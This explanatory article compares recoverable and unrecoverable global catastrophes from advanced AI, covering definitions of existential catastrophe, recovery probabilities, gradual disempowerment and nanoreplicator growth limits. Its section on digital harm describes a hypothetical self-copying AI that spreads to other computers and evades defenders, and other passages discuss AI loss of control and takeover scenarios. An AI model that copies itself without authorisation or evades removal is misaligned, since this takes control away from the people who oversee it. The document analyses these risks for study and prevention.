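# Recoverable and unrecoverable catastrophes from advanced AI: physical, digital and cultural risks compared

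## What recoverable and unrecoverable mean

The study of global catastrophic risk covers disasters that could harm people all over the world, such as nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts and, in much recent work, accidents with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) or misuse of it. Writers in this field distinguish between disasters humanity could recover from and permanent losses. Where they draw the line affects which dangers they study first. AI makes the line harder to draw because some of the harms people fear from it would be sudden and violent, while others would be slow, quiet and possibly welcome to those living through them.

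A *global catastrophe* is an event that does serious damage to human life or welfare across the world, whether or not humanity recovers. An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. People often treat the two terms as interchangeable, but Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, a guide to the field's vocabulary, warns against this. A pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be an existential one if the survivors rebuilt.

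A harm is *recoverable* if people could realistically regain what matters for a good long-term future. The definition applies to humanity as a whole. Individual deaths are permanent, and a recoverable disaster could still be the worst thing that has ever happened.

### Two cases

Suppose computer networks fail all over the world at once. Hospitals lose their records and much of their equipment, power stations trip, payments stop, and several million people die before engineers restore the last systems eleven months later. This catastrophe is recoverable, despite the deaths. An unrecoverable one might involve a single government taking control of the whole world without killing anyone. It feeds people and keeps them safe, but it forbids most of what they might have wanted to do, think or become, and its surveillance is so good that no opposition will ever remove it. Judging which catastrophe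 is worse means weighing several million deaths against a permanent loss of freedom.

The outage kills more people than the change of regime, but many writers on existential risk would still consider the change of regime worse. A generation after the outage, people can do nearly everything they could have done without it, whereas each generation under the regime inherits the same restrictions and has no chance to correct them.

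Whether a permanent regime is a catastrophe depends on how much it takes away. A world government that nobody could ever remove would be more or less harmless if all it did was set the calendar. Definitions from writers who worry about permanence therefore also require a drastic loss.

### Bostrom's grid

Convergence Analysis traces the term "existential risk" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom described the size of any risk by its scope (how many people it threatens), its intensity (how badly it would affect each of them) and its probability. He arranged scope and intensity in a grid of six boxes, each with an example.

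| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

An endurable harm may be enormously destructive, but its victims can recover from it or find ways of coping. A terminal harm annihilates its targets or cripples them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their chance to live the kind of life they aspire to. A terminal harm therefore need not kill its victims, even at the personal and local levels of the grid. Bostrom's personal examples include permanent severe brain injury and a life sentence in prison, and one of his local examples is permanent enslavement.

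In the global row, Bostrom counts a major worldwide recession, moderate global warming and a world war fought with conventional weapons as endurable. He "possibly" includes stifling cultural or religious eras like the "dark ages", even if they covered the entire globe, "provided they are transitory". He also counts a Nazi-style Reich that lasted for a decade as endurable for humanity, which could eventually recover, although it would be extremely horrible and terminal for many individuals and for the groups it persecuted.

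Later in the same paper, Bostrom classes a similar-looking event as unrecoverable. A fundamentalist religious or ecological movement comes to dominate the world at a time when advanced surveillance or mind control can make a world government stable against insurrection. Such a government might hold back humanity's development permanently. He cites Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as the familiar version. The movement's doctrine and daily life under it could be identical to those of a global dark age that ends after two centuries. The two differ only in whether they end, and somebody living in the fiftieth year of either would have trouble telling which one they were in.

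Physical disasters are easier to classify as recoverable or unrecoverable, because their severity often gives some clue to their permanence. A dead biosphere, for example, would not recover on a timescale useful to humans. Severity is a much weaker clue to whether cultural damage is permanent.

*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, criticizes the grid on moral grounds for excluding genocide from existential risk by definition, because it strikes one people and not all of them, and for putting violence on a planetary scale in a lesser category. This describes the grid accurately, but it is less clear whether the grid also belittles those events. Bostrom writes that calling a risk endurable does not make it acceptable or minor, and the categories themselves don't imply how much anyone should grieve. But he also writes that even the worst catastrophes of the past are,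 from the standpoint of humankind as a whole, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". Readers who take offence at that sentence have not misread it, though they can still use the categories without adopting its tone.

### Definitions, and three forms of permanent loss

Bostrom defines an existential risk, the box in the corner of the grid, as one where a bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This covers more than *Homo sapiens*, so if human beings gradually evolved into another species and flourished, that would not be a terminal outcome. The word "permanently" excludes harms that end, such as the decade-long Reich, and "drastically" excludes lasting but minor changes, such as the one to the calendar.

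In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into three classes by which aspects of the future have become fixed. Bostrom had used four classes, which he called bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers.

- *Extinction* is a world without humans. The impact of an asteroid many kilometres across could bring it about.
- *Unrecoverable collapse* is a world without civilisation, in which survivors never rebuild. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord gave the example of a catastrophe that wrecks the environment so badly that people live as foragers for ever after.
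- *Unrecoverable dystopia* is a world where civilisation is intact and stuck in a terrible state. Ord's example, in the same interview, is "a world in chains": a totalitarian regime gains power over the whole globe and forces people into extremely constrained lives. He conceded that this may still sound technologically impossible, and added that present trends would not have to change much to make it possible.

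Extinction gets the most attention of any existential catastrophe, and some people use "existential risk" to mean extinction alone. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) rejects that usage in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* because it leaves out other outcomes that analysts fear about as much, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover.

According to Convergence Analysis, Ord's definition of existential catastrophe includes cases where a remote chance of recovery remains, or where minor kinds of flourishing continue, as long as most of humanity's potential is lost. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague. "Unrecoverable" in this literature therefore means something like "with hardly any prospect of recovery", and disputes over a given scenario are usually about probabilities.

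An existential catastrophe also doesn't have to look like a catastrophe. Convergence Analysis points out that humanity could lose its potential slowly, or without anybody noticing. Ord compares this to parents deciding not to educate their child. Nobody suffers on the day of the decision, and the child may be happy for years, yet the damage to the adult's life may already be beyond repair.

### Deaths and permanence are separate measures

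A catastrophe's permanence is different from its death toll, though the two are easy to confuse because the most familiar existential catastrophe also kills everybody. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows the difference. Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%. At today's population, the 99% war would kill about eight billion people, and the 100% war would kill some eighty million more. Parfit thought most people would say that the difference between peace and the 99% war is the greater loss. He believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater", because the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years and, without those last eighty million people, there would be no later generations to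 live on it.

Philosophers disagree about whether Parfit judged the size of the two losses correctly, which is a question about priorities. Even if he was wrong, his example shows that a small difference in the death toll can separate a recoverable catastrophe from an unrecoverable one.

It also assumes that the survivors of the 99% war would rebuild. Bostrom's 2002 paper treats this as uncertain. A primitive society might never rebuild because its predecessors had used up the coal, oil and ores that were easiest to reach, though surviving records of how the old technology worked might make rebuilding easier. The same war, with the same initial death toll, would be recoverable if the survivors rebuilt and an unrecoverable collapse if they didn't.

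A catastrophe can also kill many people and still be recoverable. The two world wars, the Holocaust and the Spanish flu killed tens of millions of people, yet Bostrom remarks that they scarcely show on a graph of world population over the past century. Humanity as a whole recovered from them, at least in this literature's narrow sense of the word. The bloodless world government described earlier would not show on such a graph either, but it would be permanent.

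Bostrom's 2013 paper revises the grid to separate more clearly how bad a harm is from how long it lasts. In the 2002 version, one axis covered both, because permanence was part of what "terminal" meant. The later version extends the scope axis beyond "global" to "trans-generational" (affecting humanity for many generations) and "pan-generational" (affecting all or almost all generations to come). The other axis, which he now calls severity, runs from imperceptible through endurable to crushing. An existential risk must be both pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity. The axes still overlap somewhat, since "crushing" covers either death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life.

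### Physical, digital and cultural harm

*Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks scenarios into three parts: the vital system that fails, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the reasons nobody prevented or contained it. In an asteroid strike, for example, the food system fails, a dust cloud spreads the failure by blocking sunlight, and humanity lacks the means to deflect the asteroid. Some of the spreading mechanisms are replicators, or things that get themselves copied, which can be biological (a bacterium), digital (a computer worm) or cultural (an ideology). If we widen the biological group to include machines and other material hazards, we can sort AI scenarios by the medium through which harm travels.

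Physical harm spreads through matter, and the classic scenario involves molecular nanotechnology, the construction of devices from individual molecules. Bostrom imagined bacteria-sized robots that feed on dirt or other organic material and build copies of themselves from it. Such a *replicator*, a physical machine or organism that makes working copies of itself from its surroundings, could eat the biosphere, or destroy it by poisoning it, burning it or blocking out the sun. These robots remain hypothetical, and AI's role in the scenario is mostly to design them. Bostrom supposed that a mind running on a computer, once it had improved itself far beyond human level, could rapidly perfect nanotechnological designs that had defeated human engineers.

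In a digital scenario, the harm spreads through computer systems and networks. Avin and colleagues describe how a cyber attack can cascade through the world's vital systems at the speed of digital communication, shutting down health and security services and disrupting power plants and mines. A worm that copies itself from machine to machine could make the attack faster and wider. The corresponding worry about advanced AI is *self-copying AI*, a system that sets up running copies of itself on other computers without human help. Unlike a simple worm, which repeats the methods its programmer gave it, a capable AI system might devise new ones when defenders blocked the old, which would make it harder to remove.

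Cultural harm spreads through people's beliefs and values and through the behaviour of their institutions. Avin and colleagues mention ideologies and viral videos as ideas that encourage their own spread, but an AI scenario of this kind need not involve any single bad idea. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests only because they could not run without human participation. As companies replace people with AI, they gain wealth that they can use to influence policy and public opinion in favour of further replacement, while states gain new ways to shape what their citizens think. The result is called *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state that can happen without any AI system plotting it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, contrasts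 them with the older picture in which AI systems seize control quickly.

Whether a harm is physical, digital or cultural does not determine whether it is recoverable. Bostrom classes thinning of the ozone layer as recoverable and a swarm of replicators as unrecoverable, though both are physical. He separates a passing dark age from an unshakeable theocracy in the same way, though both are cultural. A catastrophe can also move from one medium to another. Avin and colleagues observe that people now share designs and do-it-yourself biology methods through online forums, so somebody could release a home-made pathogen by accident or on purpose. An idea spread over a digital network would then have caused a physical epidemic. Suppose governments respond with emergency powers, run by AI systems that make dissent very hard to organise, and keep those powers after the disease is gone. The epidemic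 might last three years and be recoverable, but the emergency government would be recoverable only if someone could later remove it.

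## How authors judge whether a loss is permanent

Permanence is a fact about the future, so someone watching an emergency government take power cannot observe whether it will last for ever. Any definition of existential catastrophe that depends on permanence therefore has to deal with uncertainty. Greaves compares definitions based on extinction, the value humanity in fact loses, the expected value it loses, and lost potential. A dictatorship that might one day fall counts as an existential catastrophe under some of these definitions but not others.

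### Extinction and actual losses

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with the extinction of the human species. Greaves revises it for two reasons. Humanity will die out eventually, if only when the universe runs down, so only premature extinction can be a catastrophe. It also would not be a catastrophe if our descendants simply moved to other planets. Her revised definition is the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. She sets this aside too, because it leaves out permanent dictatorships, unrecoverable collapse, and climate change so extreme that the Earth can permanently support far fewer people, even if extinction comes no sooner.

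To bring those cases in, she uses extinction as a benchmark for badness. The "value of the future of humanity" is whatever value would disappear if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. An existential catastrophe is then an event that brings about the loss of a large fraction of that value. (This assumes that premature extinction would be enormously bad. Some moral views deny it, and people who hold them would need another benchmark.)

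Under this second definition, nobody living through a takeover could be sure that it was an existential catastrophe. Suppose a regime seizes the whole world and, on the available evidence, has a 99% chance of lasting until humans die out. It might last that long, or a palace coup might overthrow it after thirty years and people might regain nearly everything. The takeover and the evidence available on the day are the same in both futures, but the takeover is an existential catastrophe only in the first. People at the time could still call it an existential *risk*, because risk depends on probability, and they would still have every reason to prevent it.

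If catastrophes are judged by the value lost, a trivial act can also count as an existential catastrophe. In Greaves's example, somebody helps a pedestrian across the road, and the small delay affects which people are later born, which leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later. She finds it "arguably a little strange" to count the help as an existential catastrophe, but harmless, since nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help was just as likely to end badly.

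Requiring the harm to be reasonably predictable is a better way to exclude the road-crossing than counting only the harm contained in the event itself. Counting only that harm would also exclude the standard examples, because most of the value lost through extinction or a permanent regime lies in the centuries that follow. The predictability requirement also leads naturally to a definition based on expectations.

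### Expected value

The expected value of the future is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) proposed defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord consider a world dictatorship from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. It is unclear whether this meets Bostrom's definition of an existential catastrophe, which requires permanence. Excluding it would leave out the kind of event that people should try hardest to avoid, but including it would mean calling the loss permanent even if humanity later escaped. A definition based on expected value avoids this problem, because most of the expected value is lost when the regime takes power, whatever happens afterwards. Cotton-Barratt and Ord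 would count a second existential catastrophe if the last chance of escape later disappeared, and an "existential eucatastrophe", or large gain in expected value, if humanity escaped. The term comes from "eucatastrophe", Tolkien's word for a sudden happy turn in a story.

Greaves puts the definition into a formula. Let EV be the expected value of the future, C the event in question, and X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

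EV(now) − EV(supposing C) > α × [EV(now) − EV(supposing X)]

In words, C must remove more than a fraction α of the expected value that immediate extinction would remove. She suggests 90% for α and says that 50% would also be reasonable.

For example, suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the future has an expected value of 80 today. A dictatorship then takes over, and people have a 1% chance of overthrowing it. The future is worth 100 if they succeed and 5 if they fail, so its expected value falls to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 5, or about 6. Humanity has lost about 93% of the original expected value, which passes even the 90% threshold.

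The formula still leaves open whose probabilities to use and what "supposing" means.

### Secret lock-in

The fall in people's own expectations after an event is an unreliable measure of the loss. It misses extinction, which leaves nobody to lower their expectations, and it can miss a permanent regime, because people living under it might rationally go on believing that freedom was near. It can also register a loss at the wrong time, since expectations can collapse on the day bad news arrives, even if the bad event happened years earlier.

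Greaves therefore uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports at a given time, and asks how they change when we suppose that the event occurs. The two ways of doing this, conditioning and counterfactual imaging, give different results in a case she calls "Secret lock-in".

A totalitarian dictatorship takes over the world, and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and its members have good reason to hope for victory in their lifetimes. In fact, powerful AI has made the dictatorship permanent, but only the regime's inner core knows this. Let D be the event that everyone else finds out.

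Conditioning on D, the discovery of the takeover, means asking what we should believe on learning that D has happened. Suppose the public's evidence gives permanent lock-in a probability of 10%, and the future is again worth 100 if the resistance wins and 5 if it can't. The expected value before the discovery is about 90. Discovery is strong evidence of lock-in, so the probability rises to, say, 99%, and the expected value falls to about 6. That drop is large enough for D to count as an existential catastrophe, even though D has not made the regime any stronger. Most people would instead say that the takeover was the catastrophe and that D is only the news of it.

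In counterfactual imaging, we evaluate D by what it would *bring about*. We take each possible world in which the discovery doesn't happen and move its probability to the worlds that would result if it did, keeping fixed whatever the discovery can't change. The lock-in came before the discovery, so 10% of the probability stays on worlds with lock-in. The other 90% stays on worlds without it, where people have now found convincing but misleading evidence. The expected value is still about 90, so D is not a catastrophe.

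This can sound wrong, because "if they discovered a lock-in, their prospects would be bleak" seems obviously true. It seems true because we reason backwards from the discovery to its cause, which imaging doesn't allow. Conditioning and imaging also lead to different choices in Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle where a choice is evidence of a good outcome that it does not cause.

Imaging gives the verdict most people would expect about the takeover. If we start from the evidence before the takeover and suppose that AI has made a dictatorship permanent, all the probability moves to worlds with lock-in, and the expected value collapses. This verdict depends on describing the dictatorship as permanent. If we suppose only that "a dictatorship takes over", and the earlier evidence suggested that dictatorships usually fall, the expected value could drop much less.

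Greaves concedes that calling D a catastrophe might not lead anyone to waste effort, since people could hardly make such bad news less likely without also making good news less likely. The distinction still matters for dating the catastrophe, because people could have prevented the loss before the takeover but could only learn of it by the time of the discovery.

Using evidence to set the probabilities also causes trouble with events that everyone already knows about. If a permanent lock-in happened in 2010 and was common knowledge, supposing it in 2023 would change no probabilities, so the formula would show no loss. One answer is to judge the event by the evidence people had before it occurred. Another is to use objective chances, which is what Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind. They meant something less fundamental than the chances in physics, more like the chance of all-out nuclear war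 during the Cuban missile crisis, which John F. Kennedy put at between one in three and even. The objective chance of recovery falls when the regime locks itself in, whether or not people know about it. But using objective chances requires deciding which level of description, from chemistry up to political science, sets the relevant ones, and Greaves prefers evidence for that reason.

### Potential, and a condition of permanence

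Bostrom, Ord and most other writers on the subject speak of humanity's lost *potential*. If potential means the best future that remains possible, hardly anything could reduce it. Under a dictatorship with a 1% chance of being overthrown, the best future would still be possible, so humanity's potential would be intact. Even extinction might not destroy it, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate everyone.

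Potential could instead mean the value we should expect if humanity followed the best possible course from now on. Greaves rejects this too, because the danger in many scenarios is that people would not follow that course. A permanent dictatorship, for example, would hardly be a problem if everyone in it, including the dictator, behaved as well as possible. The remaining option is to define potential as the value we should expect given how people are likely to behave, which makes a definition based on potential equivalent to the formula.

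The formula does not yet account for how long a loss lasts. Greaves imagines a powerful sadist who creates an astronomical number of people this century and subjects them all to unmitigated torture. They outnumber all the people expected to live after 2200. They leave no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200. The loss of expected value could match that of extinction, even though the world recovers. To exclude such cases, she adds the word "permanent" to her preferred definition. On one interpretation, a loss is permanent if, at every later date, the remaining future is worth much less than it would have been. The sadist's crime fails this test from 2200 onwards because life has returned to normal.

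### Recovery as a probability

Expected value combines the chance of a disaster with the chance that its damage lasts, but Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate the two in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. They list three permanent outcomes: extinction, unrecoverable collapse and permanent disempowerment. The first two are also on Ord's list. In permanent disempowerment, humanity loses meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and every realistic way of regaining it. This is broader than Ord's unrecoverable dystopia, because a disempowered population might be healthy and prosperous.

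Let p be the probability of an AI-related catastrophe on the scale of civilisation. The *recovery probability*, Q, is the chance of avoiding all three permanent outcomes, given that such a catastrophe has happened. The risk of permanent loss that passes through a catastrophe is then

p × (1 − Q)

The formula follows from the ordinary rule for multiplying probabilities, and Sienicki and Sienicki give no estimates to put into it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe this century and a 90% chance of avoiding permanent loss if one happens. The risk of permanent loss by this route is then 0.10 × (1 − 0.90), or 1%.

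Q covers prevention as well as rebuilding, because nobody can reverse extinction. It is the chance of avoiding all three outcomes after the catastrophe: extinction, permanent collapse and permanent disempowerment. Suppose the separate chances of avoiding them are 99%, 95% and 93%. Multiplying these gives about 87.5%, but this assumes that the outcomes are independent, and a single cause could produce several of them. Without that assumption, we can conclude only that Q is between 87% and 93%.

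A change in Q doesn't show whether the risk of permanent loss has risen or fallen. Suppose the 10% in the example consists of an 8% chance of network failures from which humanity would certainly recover, and a 2% chance of worse events with even odds of permanent loss. Better security cuts the network failures to 2% and the worse events to 1.6%. The risk of permanent loss falls from 1% to 0.8%, but Q also falls, from 90% to about 78%, because most of the catastrophes that security prevented were recoverable. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore warn against using Q by itself to measure success.

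They also add a second term to the total, for permanent losses that involve no catastrophe. Leaving this term out amounts to assuming that it is zero. For example, humanity might gradually hand over its influence while power and goods remain available as normal. If the chance of this were 2%, the total risk in the original example would be 3%, and preparing for disasters would not directly reduce two-thirds of it.

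Sienicki and Sienicki also advise analysts to report a failure to recover by a given date as only that, not as a permanent loss. Survivors who still have no electricity grid fifty years after a catastrophe might restore it in the eightieth year. To call the loss permanent, an analyst has to explain why every realistic way to recover will stay closed. A very low Q does not prove permanence either, because it describes uncertainty about an outcome that nobody has yet seen. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore describe a regime with a slight chance of escape as having a high risk of becoming an existential catastrophe, whereas Cotton-Barratt and Ord already count it as one.

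### Five questions about recovery

To estimate Q for a scenario, an analyst needs to know what might prevent recovery. Five questions cover the considerations that different authors raise.

1. *Are there enough survivors?* Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, ask of any extinction risk how it starts causing damage, how it grows to a global scale, and how it reaches everyone. Reaching everyone is hard, since people are scattered across the planet and depend on infrastructure to different degrees. But Sienicki and Sienicki point out that a headcount on one day settles little. The survivors must be able to have children and go on surviving.

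2. *Are knowledge and resources left to rebuild?* Bostrom worried about fuels and ores that earlier generations had used up. Sienicki and Sienicki add coordination, because a society can keep its equipment and experts and still be unable to bring them together. The answer also depends on the goal. Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complains that writers use "recovery" for anything from regaining industry to regaining a space programme that could settle other worlds.

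3. *Can people stop the cause?* Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, grade losses of control over AI by their severity and by their persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt the harm. People can contain a "bounded" loss of control, perhaps at great cost, while a "strict" one is permanent and as severe as possible, as with extinction. Official usage varies: the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not imply that loss of control is irreversible, whereas the International AI Safety Report describes it as having no clear path back. Switching off one machine may also leave others running, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, and cannot undo harm that has already spread.

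4. *Can people tell that something is wrong?* Tests may miss behaviour that appears only in real use, and Sienicki and Sienicki stress that a warning must reach somebody able to act on it. The subjects in "Secret lock-in" know that life is grim but not that it will stay so. Arepo gives a more extreme case, a civilisation that lives happily on Earth until the sun dies and never spreads into space. Some definitions make this an existential catastrophe, though nobody alive would recognise it as one.

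5. *Do people still want to reverse it, and have they the power?* On power, Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether people can in practice contest decisions and take back tasks they have delegated. A legal right to do so is worth little once they have lost the skills to manage alone. On wanting, Bostrom's example of *Brave New World* describes a population with little desire to leave. Arepo observes that humanity might also fall short of its supposed potential simply because everyone had adopted a moral view that attached no importance to creating ever more happy lives.

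These questions are easy to answer for the eleven-month network failure described earlier. For a hard case, suppose that over forty years governments everywhere hand budgets, courts and schooling to AI systems. Nobody goes hungry, and parliaments keep the right to take the work back, but none has tried for a generation.

| Question | Eleven-month outage | Forty years of delegation |
|---|---|---|
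| Enough survivors? | Yes, billions | Yes, nobody has died |
| Knowledge and resources? | Yes, including the engineers | Resources, yes, but few people still know how to do the work |
| Can people stop the cause? | They already have | Perhaps, if they accept severe disruption to services |
| Can people tell? | Nobody could miss it | They disagree about whether anything is wrong |
| Do they want to reverse it, and can they? | Yes, and they have | Few want to, and nobody has tested whether they could |

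For the outage, every answer suggests recovery. In the delegation case, having many survivors and ample resources offers little reassurance, because neither was destroyed in the first place. The other answers also affect one another. So few people want the work back that no parliament tests whether humans could do it, and the skills they would need fade each year.

An outsider could investigate part of this. Sienicki and Sienicki recommend keeping human expertise, independent fallback systems and tested procedures for switching over to them. A government could hand one court district back to human judges for a year and see whether the district coped. A successful trial would be good evidence that people could still reverse the change, at least in the courts. It would be much weaker evidence about whether they would ever want to, or whether their contentment was a free judgement on the arrangement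 or a product of it. Q is therefore harder to estimate for cultural change than for a power cut, because any recovery would depend on the wishes of people whom the change may have altered. Delegation is not a loss in itself, since people often delegate and keep the means to change their minds.

### Degrees of permanence

Arepo doubts that "permanent" and "unrecoverable" describe a useful category. Ord himself thinks that dystopias must end eventually, and that humanity is then more likely to slide into extinction or collapse than to fulfil its potential. On this view, most of the lost value comes from the early extinction, so analysts could classify these scenarios as premature extinction and drop the extra term. Arepo argues that if "unrecoverable" merely means "unlikely to recover", every setback belongs on the same scale, because each carries some risk of early extinction, however small,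 including the 2008 financial crisis. Since nobody can estimate humanity's present chances well, we might already be in an "unrecoverable" state without knowing it.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord can accept much of this. They proposed their definition because potential comes in degrees, and it draws a line at the loss of a "large fraction" of expected value. Greaves accepts that this line is vague because the concept is vague too. Arepo compares such categories to mountains and hills, which differ mainly in size, but people find both words useful without agreeing on a height that separates them. The comparison does support the narrower point that calling a scenario "unrecoverable" can't replace estimating how likely it is and how much would be lost.

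Classifying dystopias as extinctions is less convincing. Cotton-Barratt and Ord describe an inescapable regime that rules for thousands of years until a supervolcano kills everyone. The eruption causes the extinction, but the regime did most of the damage when it made escape impossible. Someone who recorded this only as an extinction might conclude that preventing such regimes mattered less than preparing for eruptions.

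The proposal also depends on measuring the loss mainly by how long civilisation lasts and how far it spreads. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to definitions based on huge quantities of lost value because such definitions assume, roughly, that we should maximise total welfare (utilitarianism), that humanity should use technology to transcend its present limits (transhumanism), and that the far future matters enormously (longtermism). They argue that most people don't share these values. Someone who cares mainly about how people live would count thousands of years of oppression as a terrible loss whatever came afterwards.

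Whether a loss counts as permanent can depend on the time scale chosen. A regime that lasted 10,000 years would span some 400 generations, and for the people born under it, it might as well be permanent. Yet 10,000 years is only 0.001% of the billion years for which the Earth may remain habitable, so a definition that averages over humanity's whole future could treat the regime as a brief interruption if a good recovery followed. Sienicki and Sienicki ask analysts to state the period they are considering and what would count as recovery. Somebody can check in 2150 whether survivors have a working electricity grid, but there is no date on which anyone could confirm that they will never have one.

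## Self-replicating machines and nanotechnology

Engineers can restore an electricity grid after a disaster partly because the disaster is over. After the release of a self-replicating machine, survivors would have to get rid of the machines before they could rebuild, while the machines kept multiplying. Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, an essay in the April 2000 issue of *Wired*, that a bomb explodes only once but one robot can become many. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) identified destructive self-replication as Joy's main concern.

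### Doubling against a fixed rate of removal

The idea of a self-copying machine is older than nanotechnology. In the 1940s and 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that a machine could, in theory, contain both the plans for a complete copy of itself and the equipment to make it, according to Nanowerk's *Gray Goo*. The engineer Eric Drexler applied the idea at the scale of molecules in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which describes "assemblers", devices smaller than a living cell that would build objects by moving molecules into chosen positions.

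*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reprints Drexler's arithmetic. He assumed a replicator of a billion atoms that places a million atoms per second, so it copies itself in 1,000 seconds, about as long as a bacterium takes under good conditions. Because every copy also makes copies, the number of machines would double 36 times in ten hours, to more than 68 billion, and in less than a day they would weigh a ton.

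Now suppose that defenders can destroy a million replicators in each 1,000-second cycle, and no more. A population of N at the start of a cycle doubles to 2N and then loses a million. Two outbreaks that start at nearly the same size have very different outcomes:

| Cycles | Outbreak of 900,000 | Outbreak of 1,100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 2 | 600,000 | 1,400,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 1,800,000 |
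| 4 | 0 | 2,600,000 |
| 10 | 0 | 103,400,000 |

In general, if defenders can remove R replicators per cycle and face N₀ of them at the start, the number left after t cycles is

R + (N₀ − R) × 2^t

until it reaches zero. Below R the population dies out, and above R it escapes. A single replicator passes a million after 20 doublings, which at Drexler's speed takes about five and a half hours. At that point the whole population weighs some 20 billionths of a gram, so the chance to contain it closes long before anybody could see it. Extra capacity helps surprisingly little. Defenders who could destroy a thousand times as many machines per cycle would gain only ten more doublings, or less than three hours.

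Bacteria also double quickly, but they have not buried the planet. They run out of food, and the viruses and predators that kill them multiply as they do, so more bacteria are killed as their numbers grow. Similarly, an outbreak of self-replicating machines would shrink if defenders could destroy more than half of them in every doubling cycle, however many there were. To be an unrecoverable harm, the machines would therefore need to be able to consume almost anything and have no predators, as well as double quickly.

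### From grey goo to ecophagy

Drexler warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could out-compete real ones, spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days". He thought a simple laboratory accident could start the process. This scenario became known as *grey goo*. According to Nanowerk, it took up only two paragraphs and a footnote in his book, but popular coverage, including a 1986 article in *Omni*, gave it a much wider audience.

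In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, published within weeks of Joy's essay, Freitas (2000) calculated how quickly replicators could convert the world's living matter into copies of themselves. He called this "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment. Living things are the likely target because they supply both carbon to build with and chemical energy, while ordinary rock supplies very little energy.

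Freitas put the smallest plausible replicator at about 70 million atoms and its copying time at about 100 seconds. He estimated the mass of all life at 5 × 10^15 kilograms, 23% of it carbon, which could become about 1.2 × 10^15 kilograms of diamond-like machinery. If the population grows as

M(t) = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the mass of the first replicator and τ is 100 seconds, it reaches that total in about 7,600 seconds, or just over two hours. (This formula assumes that each new part starts work as soon as it is finished. Simple doubling every 100 seconds would take about three hours.)

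Freitas also considered how distance and scarce ingredients would slow the machines down. Replicators drifting on the wind from a single site would need about a month to cover the globe, but if somebody had spread them evenly across a million sites, they would close the gaps in 40 minutes. A two-hour apocalypse would therefore require deliberate preparation, because an accident starts in one place. The designs he examined also contain far more sulphur than living things do, and waiting for it could make copying up to 41 times slower, though better designs might need less.

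The tightest limit is heat. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of replicators releases about 100 megajoules, so converting the whole biosphere would release about 5 × 10^23 joules. In his simplified model, a planet 4°C warmer radiates roughly 10^16 extra watts into space, about a thousand times the power that humanity generated when he wrote. Dividing the energy by that rate gives about 5 × 10^7 seconds, or around 20 months. This is his best-known figure, the time ecophagy would take if it were slow enough to warm the Earth by only about 4°C. Faster replicators would run hotter, and satellites could spot them sooner.

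Heat limits the replicators only near the end of the doublings. In one of Freitas's examples, which allows a global average temperature of 27°C, the machines copy themselves at full speed until they make up 0.001% of the mass of all life. The remaining seventeen doublings would take less than half an hour at full speed, but the heat limit stretches them over months. Almost the entire biosphere is therefore still intact when the slowdown begins, which is good news for defenders. However, the replicators already weigh about 50 million tonnes by then, and at full speed a single machine could have multiplied to that mass in under three hours.

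Freitas gives a rule for how large a defending force would have to be. To hold the population steady, the defenders' mass must be at least

(time to find and disable one replicator ÷ time for a replicator to copy itself) × mass of the replicators

If a defender needs ten seconds per target and the target takes 100 seconds to copy itself, one tonne of defenders can contain ten tonnes of replicators. Heat helps too, because replicators that copy themselves more slowly give each defender time to deal with more of them. But someone must have built the defenders beforehand. Freitas proposed stockpiles of nanorobots that cannot replicate, and his defences generally assume nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's.

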